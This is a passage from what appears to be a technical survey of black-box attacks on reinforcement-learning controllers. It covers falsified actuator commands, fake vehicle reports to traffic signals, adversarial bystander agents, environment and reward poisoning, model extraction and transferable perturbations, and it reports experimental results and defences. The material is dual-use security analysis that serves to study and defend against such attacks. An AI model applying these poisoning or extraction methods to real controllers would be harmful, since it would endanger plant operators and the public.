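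If the controller is still learning, an attacker could alter the recorded rewards so that they are based on the distance from 1.3 m. The controller would then learn to target 1.3 m and continue to do so after the attacker had left. If the controller is frozen, the effects of the other four kinds of interference last only as long as the attacker keeps interfering, apart from any physical damage.

Knowing the policy matters more for attacks with a small perturbation budget. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* found that, in simulated control tasks, the results of several such attacks varied more when the attacker had no access to the policy.

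### Altered commands

The tank attacks push the plant away from its target but not toward any particular state. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues trained an attacking policy to redirect a simulated robot that a victim policy was driving to a target. The robot was either a simple body that moves and turns (Point-Goal) or a vehicle with two driven wheels (Car-Goal). The attacking policy added a change to each of the victim's commands and earned reward for bringing the robot closer to a different place. Both policies trained for 5 million steps.

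One version of the attacker saw the victim's sensor inputs, its commands and the distance to the attacker's target. The other saw only the commands and that distance. The table gives the mean number of targets the robot reached in an episode of 1,000 steps, with the two targets at least 0.5 units apart:

| Robot | What the attacker sees | Attacker's targets reached | Victim's targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|
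| Point-Goal | Inputs and commands | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Point-Goal | Commands only | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Car-Goal | Inputs and commands | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Car-Goal | Commands only | 5.5 | 4.7 |

On both robots, the attacker that saw only the commands did better than the one that also saw the sensor inputs. This probably reflects how hard it was to learn with the larger set of inputs in 5 million steps, since an attacker can always ignore surplus inputs. Lee and colleagues instead suggest that the commands already contain enough information and that the sensor inputs acted as noise. On the Point-Goal robot, only two of five training runs with the full inputs reached a high reward, compared with four of five with the commands alone. The results also varied widely between runs, especially on the Car-Goal robot, where the standard deviations were about as large as the means.

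This attacker does not need the model's weights or architecture, but does need a working copy of the victim's policy and its environment, or a substitute for each, for training. To carry out the attack, the attacker must also be able to change commands. At one action every 180 seconds, 5 million training steps on the Darmstadt heating network would take more than 28 years, so an attacker of such a plant would have to train on a simulator.

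Feedback counteracts this attack, as it does in the tank, because a victim with correct readings steers back at the next step. Among 20 policies for the Car-Goal robot, those that often commanded the extreme values of −1 or 1 were harder for the attacker to steer, but frequent extreme commands amount to on-off control, which wears out mechanical parts. Lee and colleagues also retrained vulnerable policies under attack. This reduced the number of the attacker's targets the robot reached per episode from 10.8 to 6.0, but without any attack, the robot reached only 9.4 of its own targets instead of 11.5.

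These experiments date from 2020, and later work describes the attacks and the setting more specifically. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes LcBT, a black-box attack that searches a tree of possible actions to find damaging changes. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) explain how an attacker on board a drone could reach the commands without being able to alter the policy. The network's weights can stay in read-only memory, but the computer recalculates the commands at every step and has to hold them in writable memory until the motors receive them.

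In tests, a standard learned controller completed 40 percent of missions and crashed in 47 percent when the attacker corrupted one of its four command values. ARMOR, a controller trained to withstand false sensor data, completed 50 percent and crashed in 36 percent. Both failed every mission when the attacker corrupted all four values. Training against false sensor data thus gave little protection against false commands, and the attacker did not need to read or modify the policy.

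Attacks that alter actuator commands can also work against controllers that were not learned. In *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and Shi (2025) trained an attacker to add false values to a simulated vehicle's speed and steering commands. The attack drove the vehicle off its path even though its controller was conventional.

### False reports to traffic signals

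Some learned traffic signals are designed to count vehicles by radio. Each car broadcasts its presence, and the policy gives a green light to the approaches that seem to need it. A driver can alter the signal's observation by making one car broadcast as several. Unlike an attack in which real cars join a queue, this one adds nonexistent vehicles to the count.

In an early study, *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021), Qu, Tang and Ma simulated 493 vehicles on Monaco's road network, which has 30 signalised junctions. Thirty randomly chosen vehicles colluded to shorten their own journeys. They did not know the signals' policies, but each could report itself as up to ten vehicles, and they learned what to report over about 3,000 simulated episodes. Their average wait fell from 15.3 to 1.2 seconds, while the other vehicles'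 average wait rose from 25.3 to 40.9 seconds.

The colluders could get most of that gain without learning. When they reported ten vehicles every time, their wait fell to 2.0 seconds, a drop 94 percent as large as the trained attackers achieved. Qu and colleagues recommend that operators update the signals' policies often, since colluders might need a year or more of real driving to learn a good strategy. This advice is sound against the trained attack, but colluders who always report ten vehicles have no strategy to relearn after an update.

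*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) assumes an even weaker attacker. In a simulation of one Cologne junction with a learned controller, the attacker could see and falsify only the reports from its own approach to the junction. It could add fake vehicles to the reports, up to a fixed number in each of two lanes, but could not remove any vehicles. One version of the attack first observed which lights the controller chose and trained an imitation of the controller, while the others used fixed or random rules.

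| Attacker | Mean wait with up to 10 false vehicles per lane (s) | Mean wait with up to 20 (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random number of false vehicles | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Number chosen with the imitation | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 |

An attacker that knew nothing about the controller did at least as much harm as one that had studied it. In a separate comparison with up to ten false vehicles per lane, a white-box attacker under the same restrictions raised the wait to 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 for the imitation. The wait reached 56.4 seconds only when Saleh and colleagues dropped the restrictions and let the white-box attacker alter every input in either direction. The limits on what the attacker could falsify mattered far more than what it knew, partly because an attacker that can only add vehicles to a single approach has few choices to make.

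Saleh and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of random reports to their lack of structure, but smaller false counts may explain most of the difference. If the random numbers were evenly spread, they averaged about half the maximum. Random reports of up to 20 vehicles would then be comparable to a constant report of 10, and the two results are close, at 16.2 and 17.5 seconds.

The controller in the table was also among the more vulnerable. Across five separately trained controllers, the imitation attack with ten vehicles raised the mean wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, and the wait increased for every controller. This check contradicts the statement in the paper's limitations section that all results come from one trained controller. Even with 20 false vehicles per lane, the learned controller kept waits shorter than the fixed-time plan it would replace, which produced a wait of 38.9 seconds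 at the same junction without any attack.

Other equipment in a real signal cabinet limits the damage. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (2020) examined a connected-vehicle signal controller that did not use reinforcement learning. It notes that false messages may change the length and order of green phases but not the permitted combinations of green lights, because separate monitoring units protect those. An attacker can therefore cause delay but not conflicting greens. The paper also warns that an attacker can sign false messages correctly, so that they pass the identity check.

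### Legitimate behaviour in shared surroundings

An attacker who shares the victim's surroundings can mislead the victim without falsifying its observations. Gleave and co-authors introduced such attackers in 2019 as "adversarial policies", training a second agent in the victim's environment to act in ways that produced genuine but misleading observations. In the usual form of the method, the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, so the two compete directly.

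An attacker on the road seldom knows the victim's reward and need not be competing with the victim. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore used a driving simulator to train attacker-controlled bystander vehicles, which take no part in the victims' task but change the traffic around them. The bystanders' reward is based on visible signs of failure, namely damage to the victims and delay in their task, instead of the victims' private reward. Because each vehicle sees only its surroundings, a second network estimates this reward from what the vehicle can observe.

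The victims' success rate fell by 80 percent in a highway scenario and by 40 percent at an intersection. Peng and colleagues also tested combat scenarios from the computer game StarCraft II, where the rate fell by 87 to 96 percent. More attacking agents and harder tasks for the victims made the attack easier.

A bystander needs very little access during the attack, since anyone may drive on a public road, but preparing for it takes a lot of practice. On one game map, the attackers needed 2 million episodes of practice against victims with fixed policies, or 18 million with an older way of calculating the attackers' reward. An attacker couldn't practice that many times on a real road, so they would need a simulator that contains the victim's policy or something that behaves like it. None of these experiments tested whether a strategy practiced in a simulator works on real vehicles.

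### Controllers that are still learning

Attacks on learning are called poisoning. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a paper about training language models on human preferences, sorts earlier attacks on reinforcement learners by whether they alter rewards, actions or environments. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker influences only the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. Changing the parameters requires access to the model, so of the two, only data poisoning is available to a black-box attacker.

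In *Spiking Pitch Black*, Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022) restricted the attacker to changing physical parameters of the environment, such as terrain or wind, and not the victim's readings, commands or rewards. They call this setting "double black box" because the attacker does not know how the victim learns or how the environment responds. The attacker still observes the victim's states and actions throughout training, and it prepares its strategy on a practice agent of its own.

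In the simpler experiment, an agent learned to cross a small simulated landscape in which the difference in height between neighbouring cells determined how often a move succeeded. By changing heights, the attacker taught the agent to go around the edge instead of taking the best route. Agents using two of the three learning algorithms adopted the attacker's route completely within 500 training episodes, and the agent using the third had adopted 80 percent of it by then. The changes were not subtle, since the attacker altered roughly 40 to 54 percent of the terrain parameters.

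The second experiment used a simulated spacecraft that learns to land between two flags. The attacker adjusted the wind after every 80 training episodes to teach the craft to hover beside the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps. Two of the learning algorithms produced flights more than 90 percent similar to the attacker's model after two or three adjustments. A third, which updates its policy more slowly, took ten. The attacker's strategies worked even when the practice agent and the victim used different algorithms. The victims kept hovering in normal wind after training.

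Few operators let a controller learn on a live plant, so the closest practical equivalent to this attack is probably tampering with the simulator where the controller trains. Wind and terrain in a simulator are settings in a file, so a supplier or contractor who can edit them has the influence that Xu and colleagues assume. The attacker would also need to see the training runs, and an operator who compared the settings with the real plant might notice changes as large as those in the landscape experiment.

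This line of work has since produced further attacks and a remedy. *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, 2023) adds a method in which agents recover poisoned policies by sharing knowledge of their environments.

### Goals, and how reward can hide harm

Attackers may want to lower the controller's reward, break a safety limit, bring the plant to a particular state, wear out equipment or gain information. Researchers often report only the lost reward from their experiments, but an attacker can achieve one of the other goals while the reward stays high.

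Suppose the tank's reward at each step is minus the distance from 1.0 m, and the rim is at 1.05 m. A run that spends 100 steps at 1.04 m scores −4 and spills nothing. A run that spends 98 steps at exactly 1.0 m and two steps at 1.1 m gets a much higher score, −0.2, even though the water goes over the rim in those two steps. The robot-hand experiment by Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, produced the same pattern.

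If the attacker falsifies the readings, even the reward becomes unreliable. With the sensor reading 0.3 m low, a reward calculated from that reading is a perfect zero, because the measured water level is 1.0 m. Saleh and colleagues calculated waiting times from the true traffic, which is easy in a simulator, but the operator of a real plant may have only the falsified readings.

An average can also hide who an attack harms. At the junction in Cologne, ten false vehicles per lane cut the wait on the attacker's approach from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds and raised it on the other approaches from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. The controller gave the attacker's approach 66 percent of the green time, up from 46 percent. The network-wide average of 15.4 seconds indicates a problem, but doesn't show that the attacker's approach benefits at the expense of the others.

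Reward also doesn't show whether the attacker has driven the system to a chosen state. Lee's robot arrives where the attacker wants it, and Xu's spacecraft hovers safely beside a flag. The reward falls in both cases, but random interference could lower it by just as much. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists RAT, a black-box attack that causes targeted failures in simulated robots. An experiment evaluating such attacks has to record how often the plant reaches the attacker's chosen state.

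Attackers may also pursue several goals at once. Wang and colleagues rewarded their attacker for driving the vehicle off its path, using little energy and avoiding an alarm. One training algorithm produced an attacker that caused a tracking error of 3,154 and used 10,007 of energy, in the paper's units, and another produced one that caused an error of 1,362 and used 4,079. Which attack is better depends on how the attacker weighs damage against energy use.

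An attack can wear out equipment with almost no effect on the reward. If the tank's sensor reads alternately 0.1 m too high and 0.1 m too low, the pump alternates between 0.58 and 0.42. In a large tank the level barely moves, but the motor changes speed at every step.

An attacker who wants information may leave the plant unchanged. For example, recording sensor readings and commands to copy the controller does not lower the reward or break a safety limit. An experiment therefore has to measure the attacker's success by what they learn, such as how often the copy chooses the same action as the original.

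## Reconstructing a controller from its behaviour

Model extraction means building a copy of a policy from its observed behaviour and whatever else the attacker knows. The attacker may want to predict the controller's next action, reproduce its whole input-output map, recover its parameters, or work out the reward and safety limits behind it. These goals require different amounts of evidence, and some cannot be achieved however much behaviour the attacker records.

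### Four things to recover

| What the attacker recovers | In the tank | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | The pump will run at 0.66 in this step | Choosing the moment to interfere |
| The input-output map | The pump speed at every level | Preparing false readings offline; using or selling the copy |
| The parameters | The constants 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 | Any white-box attack |
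| The reward or safety limits | The target of 1.0 m and the height of the rim | Choosing the damage that matters most |

Predicting the controller's next action is the easiest task, because the attacker only has to be right about the plant's current state. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) uses such predictions in two-player games, where the attacker learns to imitate the victim while training a policy to beat it.

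*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two standards for copying a controller's input-output map. Accuracy extraction produces a copy that does the task as well as the original, while fidelity extraction produces one that takes the same actions, including the original's mistakes. A pump controller with a gain of 1.0 instead of 0.8 would also hold the tank at 1.0 m, so it would meet the accuracy standard. It would not meet the fidelity standard, because at 1.2 m it would run the pump at 0.70 instead of 0.66. Accuracy is enough for someone who wants to sell a stolen controller, but someone looking for readings that mislead the original needs fidelity, because a different controller may have different weaknesses.

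An attacker cannot determine a controller's parameters from its behaviour alone. The tank's formula, 0.5 + 0.8(x − 1.0), gives the same speeds as 0.8x − 0.3, so no recording can show which one the engineer used. Chen and colleagues give equivalent reasons for networks, where different weights can produce identical outputs and some neurons never contribute to the output. This ambiguity gives the operator only limited protection, because two networks with the same map also respond identically to small changes of input. An attacker with a perfect copy of the map could therefore compute the original's gradients without its weights. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats stealing a network's architecture as a separate kind of extraction, useful mainly to someone who wants to build on the design.

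Rewards are harder to infer than actions. If the tank's developers doubled every reward, the best policy would stay the same, and watching a controller keep the water at 1.0 m doesn't reveal where the rim is. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies a simple version of the problem, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. An observer sees the choices but not the payoffs, and tries to infer what the learner believes each option is worth. The method assumes that the observer can estimate the learner's probability of choosing each option, and that a known type of formula connects those probabilities to the beliefs. Attackers can work with less than the full reward. In Fan and colleagues' work, the attacker learns an objective for its attack from recorded behaviour.

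### Two readings of the water tank

Suppose an eavesdropper records a level of 1.0 m with a pump speed of 0.5 and later, after the inflow has risen, a level of 1.25 m with a speed of 0.7. If the eavesdropper knows that the rule is a straight line, these two pairs determine it, as the two queries described earlier did, with a gain of (0.7 − 0.5) / (1.25 − 1.0) = 0.8. The limits of the pump's speed then give clipping points of 0.375 m and 1.625 m, so the eavesdropper has recovered the whole controller without submitting any queries.

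Nearly all of that knowledge came from assuming a straight line. A controller that follows the line up to 1.3 m and then runs the pump at full speed fits both pairs equally well, and so does a neural network that switches the pump off at 1.4 m. An attacker cannot tell these controllers apart using only recordings made at or below 1.25 m.

The attacker faces two obstacles, identifiability and coverage. Identifiability is whether an unlimited supply of a given kind of data could single out one answer. Pairs from every possible level would identify a network's map but not its weights. Coverage is whether the attacker's recordings include the situations that matter. More data of the same kind cannot fix a failure of identifiability, but it can fix a failure of coverage, possibly as soon as the plant first operates abnormally.

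Recordings of a controller that keeps its system steady cover few situations. If the inflow to the tank never changed, a year of recordings would contain only the pair (1.0, 0.5), and every possible gain would fit it. Small disturbances help only if the measurements are precise. Suppose one of the two recorded levels may be wrong by 1 cm. The eavesdropper's estimate of the gain then lies between 0.77 and 0.83 if the levels are 1.00 and 1.25 m, but anywhere between 0.53 and 1.6 if they are 1.00 and 1.02 m.

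Recordings leave far larger gaps when a policy has many inputs. If a policy has ten inputs and an attacker divides each into ten ranges, there are 10 billion combinations. A year of recordings taken every 180 seconds can include at most 0.002 percent of them. An attacker who only wants to predict normal operation can ignore the rest, since the plant seldom reaches them, but one who plans to falsify readings has to account for them, because the false readings may form combinations that were never recorded.

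### Searching from the training objective

Knowledge of how the developers trained the controller can make up for poor coverage. Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, work out how far this can go. Their attacker looks for parameters θ̂ that satisfy

max over all states s of ‖π_θ̂(s) − π_θ*(s)‖ ≤ ψ,

where θ* stands for the controller's real parameters and ψ is the largest error the attacker will accept. Because the condition applies to the worst state, a copy that is excellent in normal operation and wrong in one rare situation fails it. The attacker has recorded pairs of state and action but could not choose them, and Sajid and colleagues set no minimum for their number or variety. They point out that such pairs cannot meet the condition by themselves.

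The additional information is a noisy copy of the training objective J(θ), the expected discounted return of a policy with parameters θ. For any θ, the attacker can compute a value within a known amount, m̄, of the true J(θ). The error reflects the attacker's imperfect knowledge of the plant, the reward and the starting conditions. In practice, this means the attacker has a fairly accurate simulator and a fairly good idea of the reward.

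The offline phase of the attack uses no recordings. Training adjusts the parameters until the objective J stops improving, so the real parameters should be at a point where the gradient of J is zero. The attacker scores policies on a regular grid of parameter values, estimates the gradient from differences in score between nearby policies, and fits a smooth function to the estimates. A solver then searches for parameter settings where the fitted gradient is zero within an error margin, each at least a distance b from those already found, until it finds no more.

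The margin an attacker needs depends on the quality of their simulator. When the attacker compares scores a small step c apart, noise adds an error of up to 2m̄/c to the gradient, and the curvature of J adds up to cL, where L limits how fast the gradient changes. A shorter step reduces the curvature error but increases the error from noise. The sum of these two bounds is at least 2√(2m̄L) for any step, so an attacker with a poor simulator needs a wider margin, which tends to let in more false candidates.

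In the online phase, the attacker checks the candidates against the recorded pairs and discards any whose action differs from a recorded one by more than ψ. Sajid and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the offline search finds at least one candidate within b of the real parameters. If a change in the parameters alters the action by at most G times the size of the change, choosing b no larger than ψ/G keeps that candidate's action within ψ of the real policy's action in every state. The attacker therefore keeps this candidate, but may not know which of the remaining candidates it is.

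They tested the method on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and driving a car out of a valley, with controllers trained by PPO:

| Measure | Pendulum | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted error, ψ | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Candidates from the offline phase | 2,047 | 9,136 |
| Candidates within b of the real parameters | 5 | 7 |
| Recorded pairs in each of 25 runs | 150 | 150 |
| Candidates left after shortlisting | 1 to 13, mean 4.24 | 2 to 23, mean 6.13 |
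| Largest error of one survivor over random states | 0.037 | 0.463 |

A short recording eliminated more than 99 percent of the candidates, which is the most worrying result for an operator whose reward and simulator are known. One mountain-car run also shows the coverage problem. Three candidates remained after it, and one of them matched the whole recorded trajectory but exceeded the accepted error elsewhere. Sajid and colleagues could tell it was wrong because they had the real policy. An attacker would have needed further recordings to choose among the three.

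The mountain-car result is also much less precise than the pendulum result. The driving force in the usual version of mountain-car ranges from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.55 is more than a quarter of the full range.

The results also do not quite fit the theory. Every candidate within b of the real parameters should survive the shortlisting, so no pendulum run should end with fewer than five candidates, yet at least one ended with a single candidate. The most likely cause is G, which the team estimated from data and may have set too low. If so, the proof does not strictly apply to these runs, even though the surviving candidates the team examined were accurate. The proof also assumes that training ended exactly where the gradient is zero, but developers often stop when the training budget runs out or the controller seems good enough.

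The offline algorithm takes the network's architecture and the bounds of its parameters as inputs, so this attacker is in NIST's grey-box group and isn't black-box in the strictest sense. The method as Sajid and colleagues describe it also can't handle a controller of ordinary size, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The pendulum network has 11 parameters, and three values of each give 177,147 grid points. They describe the mountain-car network as having three layers of 13 neurons, which implies more than 200 parameters and, at three values each, more than 10⁹⁵ points. They can't have scored a full grid of that size, and their account of the experiment doesn't give the size of the grid they used.

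### Copying by imitation

Imitation learning trains a new network to take the actions an expert took. It avoids the search over parameters and requires no knowledge of the architecture. Developers normally use it to teach robots from human demonstrations. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) used it to copy trained policies in CartPole, a simulation in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright.

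Their attacker recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of a policy's normal operation and trained a copy on them. The copy could also practise in a replica of the environment, and the recordings included the reward at every step, which an eavesdropper on a real plant might never see. To test the copies, Behzadan and Hsu prepared small changes to the sensor readings that misled the copy, then counted how many of those changes also altered the original's action in an episode of 500 steps:

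| Algorithm that trained the original | 1,000 recorded steps | 2,500 recorded steps | 5,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.3 | 78.2 | 175.1 |
| A2C | 21.6 | 151.5 | 156.4 |
| PPO | 74.7 | 113.0 | 173.9 |

Longer recordings gave more useful copies for all three algorithms, with a steep improvement for DQN. The counts leave out how many changes the attacker tried, so they are not success rates. On a plant that acts every 180 seconds, 5,000 steps would take a little over ten days to record, which would hardly hinder an intruder who can already listen. However, CartPole has only four inputs and two possible actions.

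In a second experiment, the attacker used the copy only to judge when to interfere and which action would do the most harm, on the assumption that every falsified reading would produce the intended action. With 6 to 11 such readings per episode, the original controllers lost an average of between 478 and 491 of a possible 500 points, and even the copies made from 1,000 steps were good enough. Finding a small false reading that works requires a more accurate copy than choosing when to interfere does.

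A copy made from recordings can fail when it takes over the controls, because a mistake puts the plant in a state that the original might never have visited and for which the copy has no example. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates the classic result that the copy's shortfall over T steps can be as large as T²ε, where ε measures its error in imitating the original. For a day of 480 steps and an ε of 0.001, that upper limit is about 230, compared with about 0.5 if mistakes did not build on one another. The tank's feedback would correct most small mistakes, so real losses may be far smaller. An attacker who only predicts the next action avoids this problem, because the original stays in control and each prediction starts from a real state, but forecasting the plant an hour ahead lets errors build up again.

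An attacker who can query the controller can learn what it would do in the states that the copy reaches, even if recordings of the controller don't include them. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compared copying with and without such queries, though its purpose was to turn networks into readable programs. In the environments it tested, querying the original network about the states that the copy reached worked better than learning from recordings of the original. A passive eavesdropper can only learn from recordings.

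Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who can start the policy in different normal situations and watch it, but cannot choose individual inputs. Their attack first guesses which family of algorithm trained the policy. They trained 50 policies with each of five algorithms and taught a classifier to recognise the algorithm from a sequence of actions. In CartPole, the classifier was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing, and 72 percent of the time when the policies had an extra layer. The attack then builds a copy using the guessed algorithm, with a second network to push the copy to behave indistinguishably from the original. Copies built on the wrong algorithm rarely matched the original's reward.

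Copies built with the right training algorithm could match the original controller. For PPO, the copy's choice of actions was very close to the original's in 97 percent of states. Policies that Chen and colleagues trained from scratch with the same algorithm, without imitating the original, earned high rewards but behaved quite differently. Training on the same task with the same method can evidently produce different controllers, so an attacker who only repeats the training does not have a copy.

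The same experiments show how incomplete a good copy can be. An owner can watermark a policy by training it to take prescribed actions in a few artificial states that never occur in normal operation. When Chen and colleagues copied policies watermarked in this way, the copies did as well as the originals at the normal task but failed to reproduce the watermark. This makes theft harder for owners to prove, as Chen and colleagues point out. Their attacker would also have missed any other behaviour reserved for unusual states, such as an emergency response.

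An attacker with a protected copy of the controller in a laboratory can submit any input, as often as they like, but may not know which inputs are realistic. In *Stealthy Imitation*, Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz (2024) assume that the attacker has no access to the environment and does not even know the range of the inputs. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, their attack uses disagreements between the attacker's imitation and the controller to move its queries gradually toward the states that the controller encounters in operation.

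To record a real control loop passively, an attacker must intercept both the sensor readings and the commands sent in response. *Physical Layer Security for Sensing-Communication-Computing-Control Closed Loop* (2026) models such an eavesdropper on a wireless loop in which a ground sensor reports to an airborne hub and the hub sends commands to a robot. Its security condition limits the total useful information leaked from both links, counting only a fraction of the raw sensor data as useful. Encrypting only one link would prevent the eavesdropper from pairing readings with commands, but would still expose information on the unencrypted link.

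### What actions reveal about the plant

A policy's actions can reveal the environment it was trained in. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) noticed that a simulated robot kept walking around obstacles they had removed. The robot had memorised the map and was not navigating by sight. Its detours give anyone who queries the policy information about a building they may never have seen.

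Pan and colleagues tried to recover the floor plans of 20 simulated buildings, each a grid of 7 by 7 cells, from the actions of robots that sensed the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. Their method proposes a plan, trains a new policy on it and compares that policy's actions with the robot's. It then recombines the plans whose policies matched best, in a process modelled on natural selection. The method classified 95.8 percent of the cells correctly when it had access to the probability of every action, and 89.6 percent when it had access only to the chosen action. The improvement over a random search, which reached 69 and 61 percent, was less dramatic.

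To study a worst case, Pan and colleagues gave the attacker in these tests query access, the reward and the set of possible states. They describe the problem as ill-posed, because several environments can lead to the same policy. The search worked because the attacker knew that the free cells in a building had to connect and that walls had to be one cell thick. This knowledge resembles the straight-line assumption in the tank example, which excluded most of the controllers that fit the two recorded pairs.

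In a second set of tests, the attacker had to identify which environment in a list the policy came from. The candidates differed in details such as the weight of a robot's torso or the friction of a road. The attacker trained its own policies in each candidate environment, recorded how well they performed in all the others, and looked for the same pattern in the target policy. It chose correctly 81 to 94 percent of the time from lists of five to nine candidates. Pan and colleagues note that policies that work well under many conditions should leak less, because their behaviour depends less on any single condition.

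More recent work on training-data leakage concerns robots controlled by large vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists VLALeaks, an attack that tries to determine whether a given example was in such a model's training data. The attack was tested on the model offline, without running a robot.

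An attacker may also learn the plant instead of the policy. *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (Mattos, Bhaya and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sits between plant and controller, reads the data in both directions and adds signals small enough to stay below an alarm threshold. Data from a linear plant are complete when they contain n + mL independent patterns, where n is the number of internal states, m is the number of inputs and L is the number of steps in each stretch of behaviour the attacker uses to describe the plant. The tank has one state and one input, so stretches of three steps require four patterns. A thousand records of a steady level contain only one pattern, so the attacker has to disturb the plant. The paper's scheme adds one pattern at each step until the set is complete. There is no comparable count for a neural network,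 because it can behave differently in a state the attacker has not tried.

Evidence from physical machines is scarce. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes extraction attacks on deep reinforcement learning as still limited compared with those on classifiers, and the policy copies described above all came from simulated tasks. Among recent studies of physical controllers, the closest is by Fan and colleagues, whose experiments include a small robot vehicle. But their attack can use recordings of a different controller, so its success does not show that their substitute policy reproduced the real one. It suggests that some attackers do not need an accurate copy.

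## Attacks prepared on a substitute model or by queries

An attacker without a controller's weights can prepare an attack on a substitute model and then use it against the real controller. An attack that also works there is said to transfer. An attacker who can query the controller can instead measure how its output responds to small changes in its input and calculate the attack from those measurements. Both methods need something in place of the weights, such as a simulator, recordings or thousands of queries.

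### Why an attack can transfer

Suppose an attacker wants the water tank to overflow and can falsify the level reading by at most 5 cm. For small changes, the effect on the danger of overflow is roughly a product:

change in danger = A × B × C × (change in reading).

A is how much the danger grows for each metre the water rises, B is how much the level changes per unit of pump speed, and C is how much the pump speed changes for each metre the reading rises. A is positive because higher water is closer to the rim, and B is negative because pumping lowers the level. For the tank's controller, C is 0.8. The product of the three is negative, so the attacker does the most damage by lowering the reading by the full 5 cm. The water then settles at 1.05 m, level with the rim.

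The attacker can work out which way to falsify the reading without knowing the true value of C, because the direction depends only on the sign of the product. Any controller that keeps the tank steady has to pump faster when the level rises, so C is always positive. A and B describe the tank and the pump, so they don't depend on the controller. A substitute controller with a gain of 0.5 or 2 would therefore change the size of the product but not its sign.

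A policy with many inputs has a separate C for each, and a substitute will get some of the signs wrong. If all inputs matter equally and the substitute has the right sign for a fraction p of them, the transferred attack has 2p − 1 times the effect of a perfect one. With 80 percent of the signs right, the attack keeps 60 percent of the effect. Random noise gets about half of the signs right, so its effects tend to cancel. The formula only holds for small changes. Larger changes, even random ones, can give a network inputs unlike any in its training, and it may respond poorly in ways the formula doesn't predict.

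An attack transfers poorly if it relies on a quirk of the substitute model. For example, if the substitute happens to stop the pump at a reading of exactly 0.97 m, an attack built around that reading would achieve little against a controller without the same fault.

### Early attacks on game-playing agents

Researchers first developed these attacks on computer games. In 2017, Huang and co-authors showed that false images prepared using one game-playing policy could mislead another, even one trained by a different algorithm. That same year, Behzadan and Munir published the "policy induction" attack, which used a replica of the target agent to disrupt it while it was learning to play Pong.

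Both attacks assumed access to the training environment, but Inkawhich and colleagues removed that assumption. Their attacker intercepts and alters the game images, and may also observe the agent's actions, its rewards or both. It uses these observations to train its own network, which may imitate the agent's actions, predict the agent's future reward or predict the next image. The attacker then calculates which small changes to an image most disturb its own network's output, and applies them to the images the agent receives.

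In four Atari games, the imitating network was about as useful to the attacker as a substitute agent trained in the game itself. Attacks using the reward predictor generally needed a larger perturbation budget to do the same damage. The image predictor was usually the weakest, but it roughly matched the others in Breakout, where the next image is fully predictable.

An image predictor makes no decisions, yet it worked as a substitute, which suggests that a substitute doesn't have to resemble the target closely. Inkawhich and colleagues propose that networks trained on related tasks rely on the same features of the input, such as the position of a ball. They also found that calculating the attack in many small steps worked no better than calculating it in a single step. They suspect that the many-step version fitted the attacker's network too closely, including quirks that the target doesn't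 share.

This attacker needs long recordings. The training went through many rounds of 100,000 steps each, and collecting 100,000 steps from a controller that acts every 180 seconds would take 208 days.

Zhao and colleagues trained a network on 500 recorded episodes to predict an agent's future actions. It predicted the next action correctly 86 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the game, and the next ten actions 82 to 97 percent of the time. In CartPole, false observations prepared with this network changed the agent's action more often than random noise of the same size, but lowered the score by about the same amount. An agent can often recover from one wrong action, so changing more actions does not necessarily lower its score further. Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier studies should have used random noise as their baseline, because without it nobody could tell how much calculating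 the false observations had contributed.

The calculated attack was more useful for timing, because Zhao and colleagues could alter a single image to change an action that the agent took several steps later. With a budget above 0.7, this worked more than 70 percent of the time for every agent and game. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in the paper's example images, such a change would be easy to see. The attack also counted as a success if the later action simply differed from the original, which is much easier to achieve than making a vehicle crash at a chosen moment.

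Zhao and colleagues found that their attacks became less effective the longer they lasted. They think this happened because the attacks pushed the game into states missing from the predictor's training data. The same lack of coverage also limits copies made from recordings.

Random noise is a stronger baseline against some agents than others. Inkawhich and colleagues found that small random noise alone badly impaired ordinary Atari agents, so they attacked only agents that had trained with noise. The calculated attacks still worked on those agents, so the damage did not come simply from a general weakness to disturbed images.

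### Measuring the controller by queries

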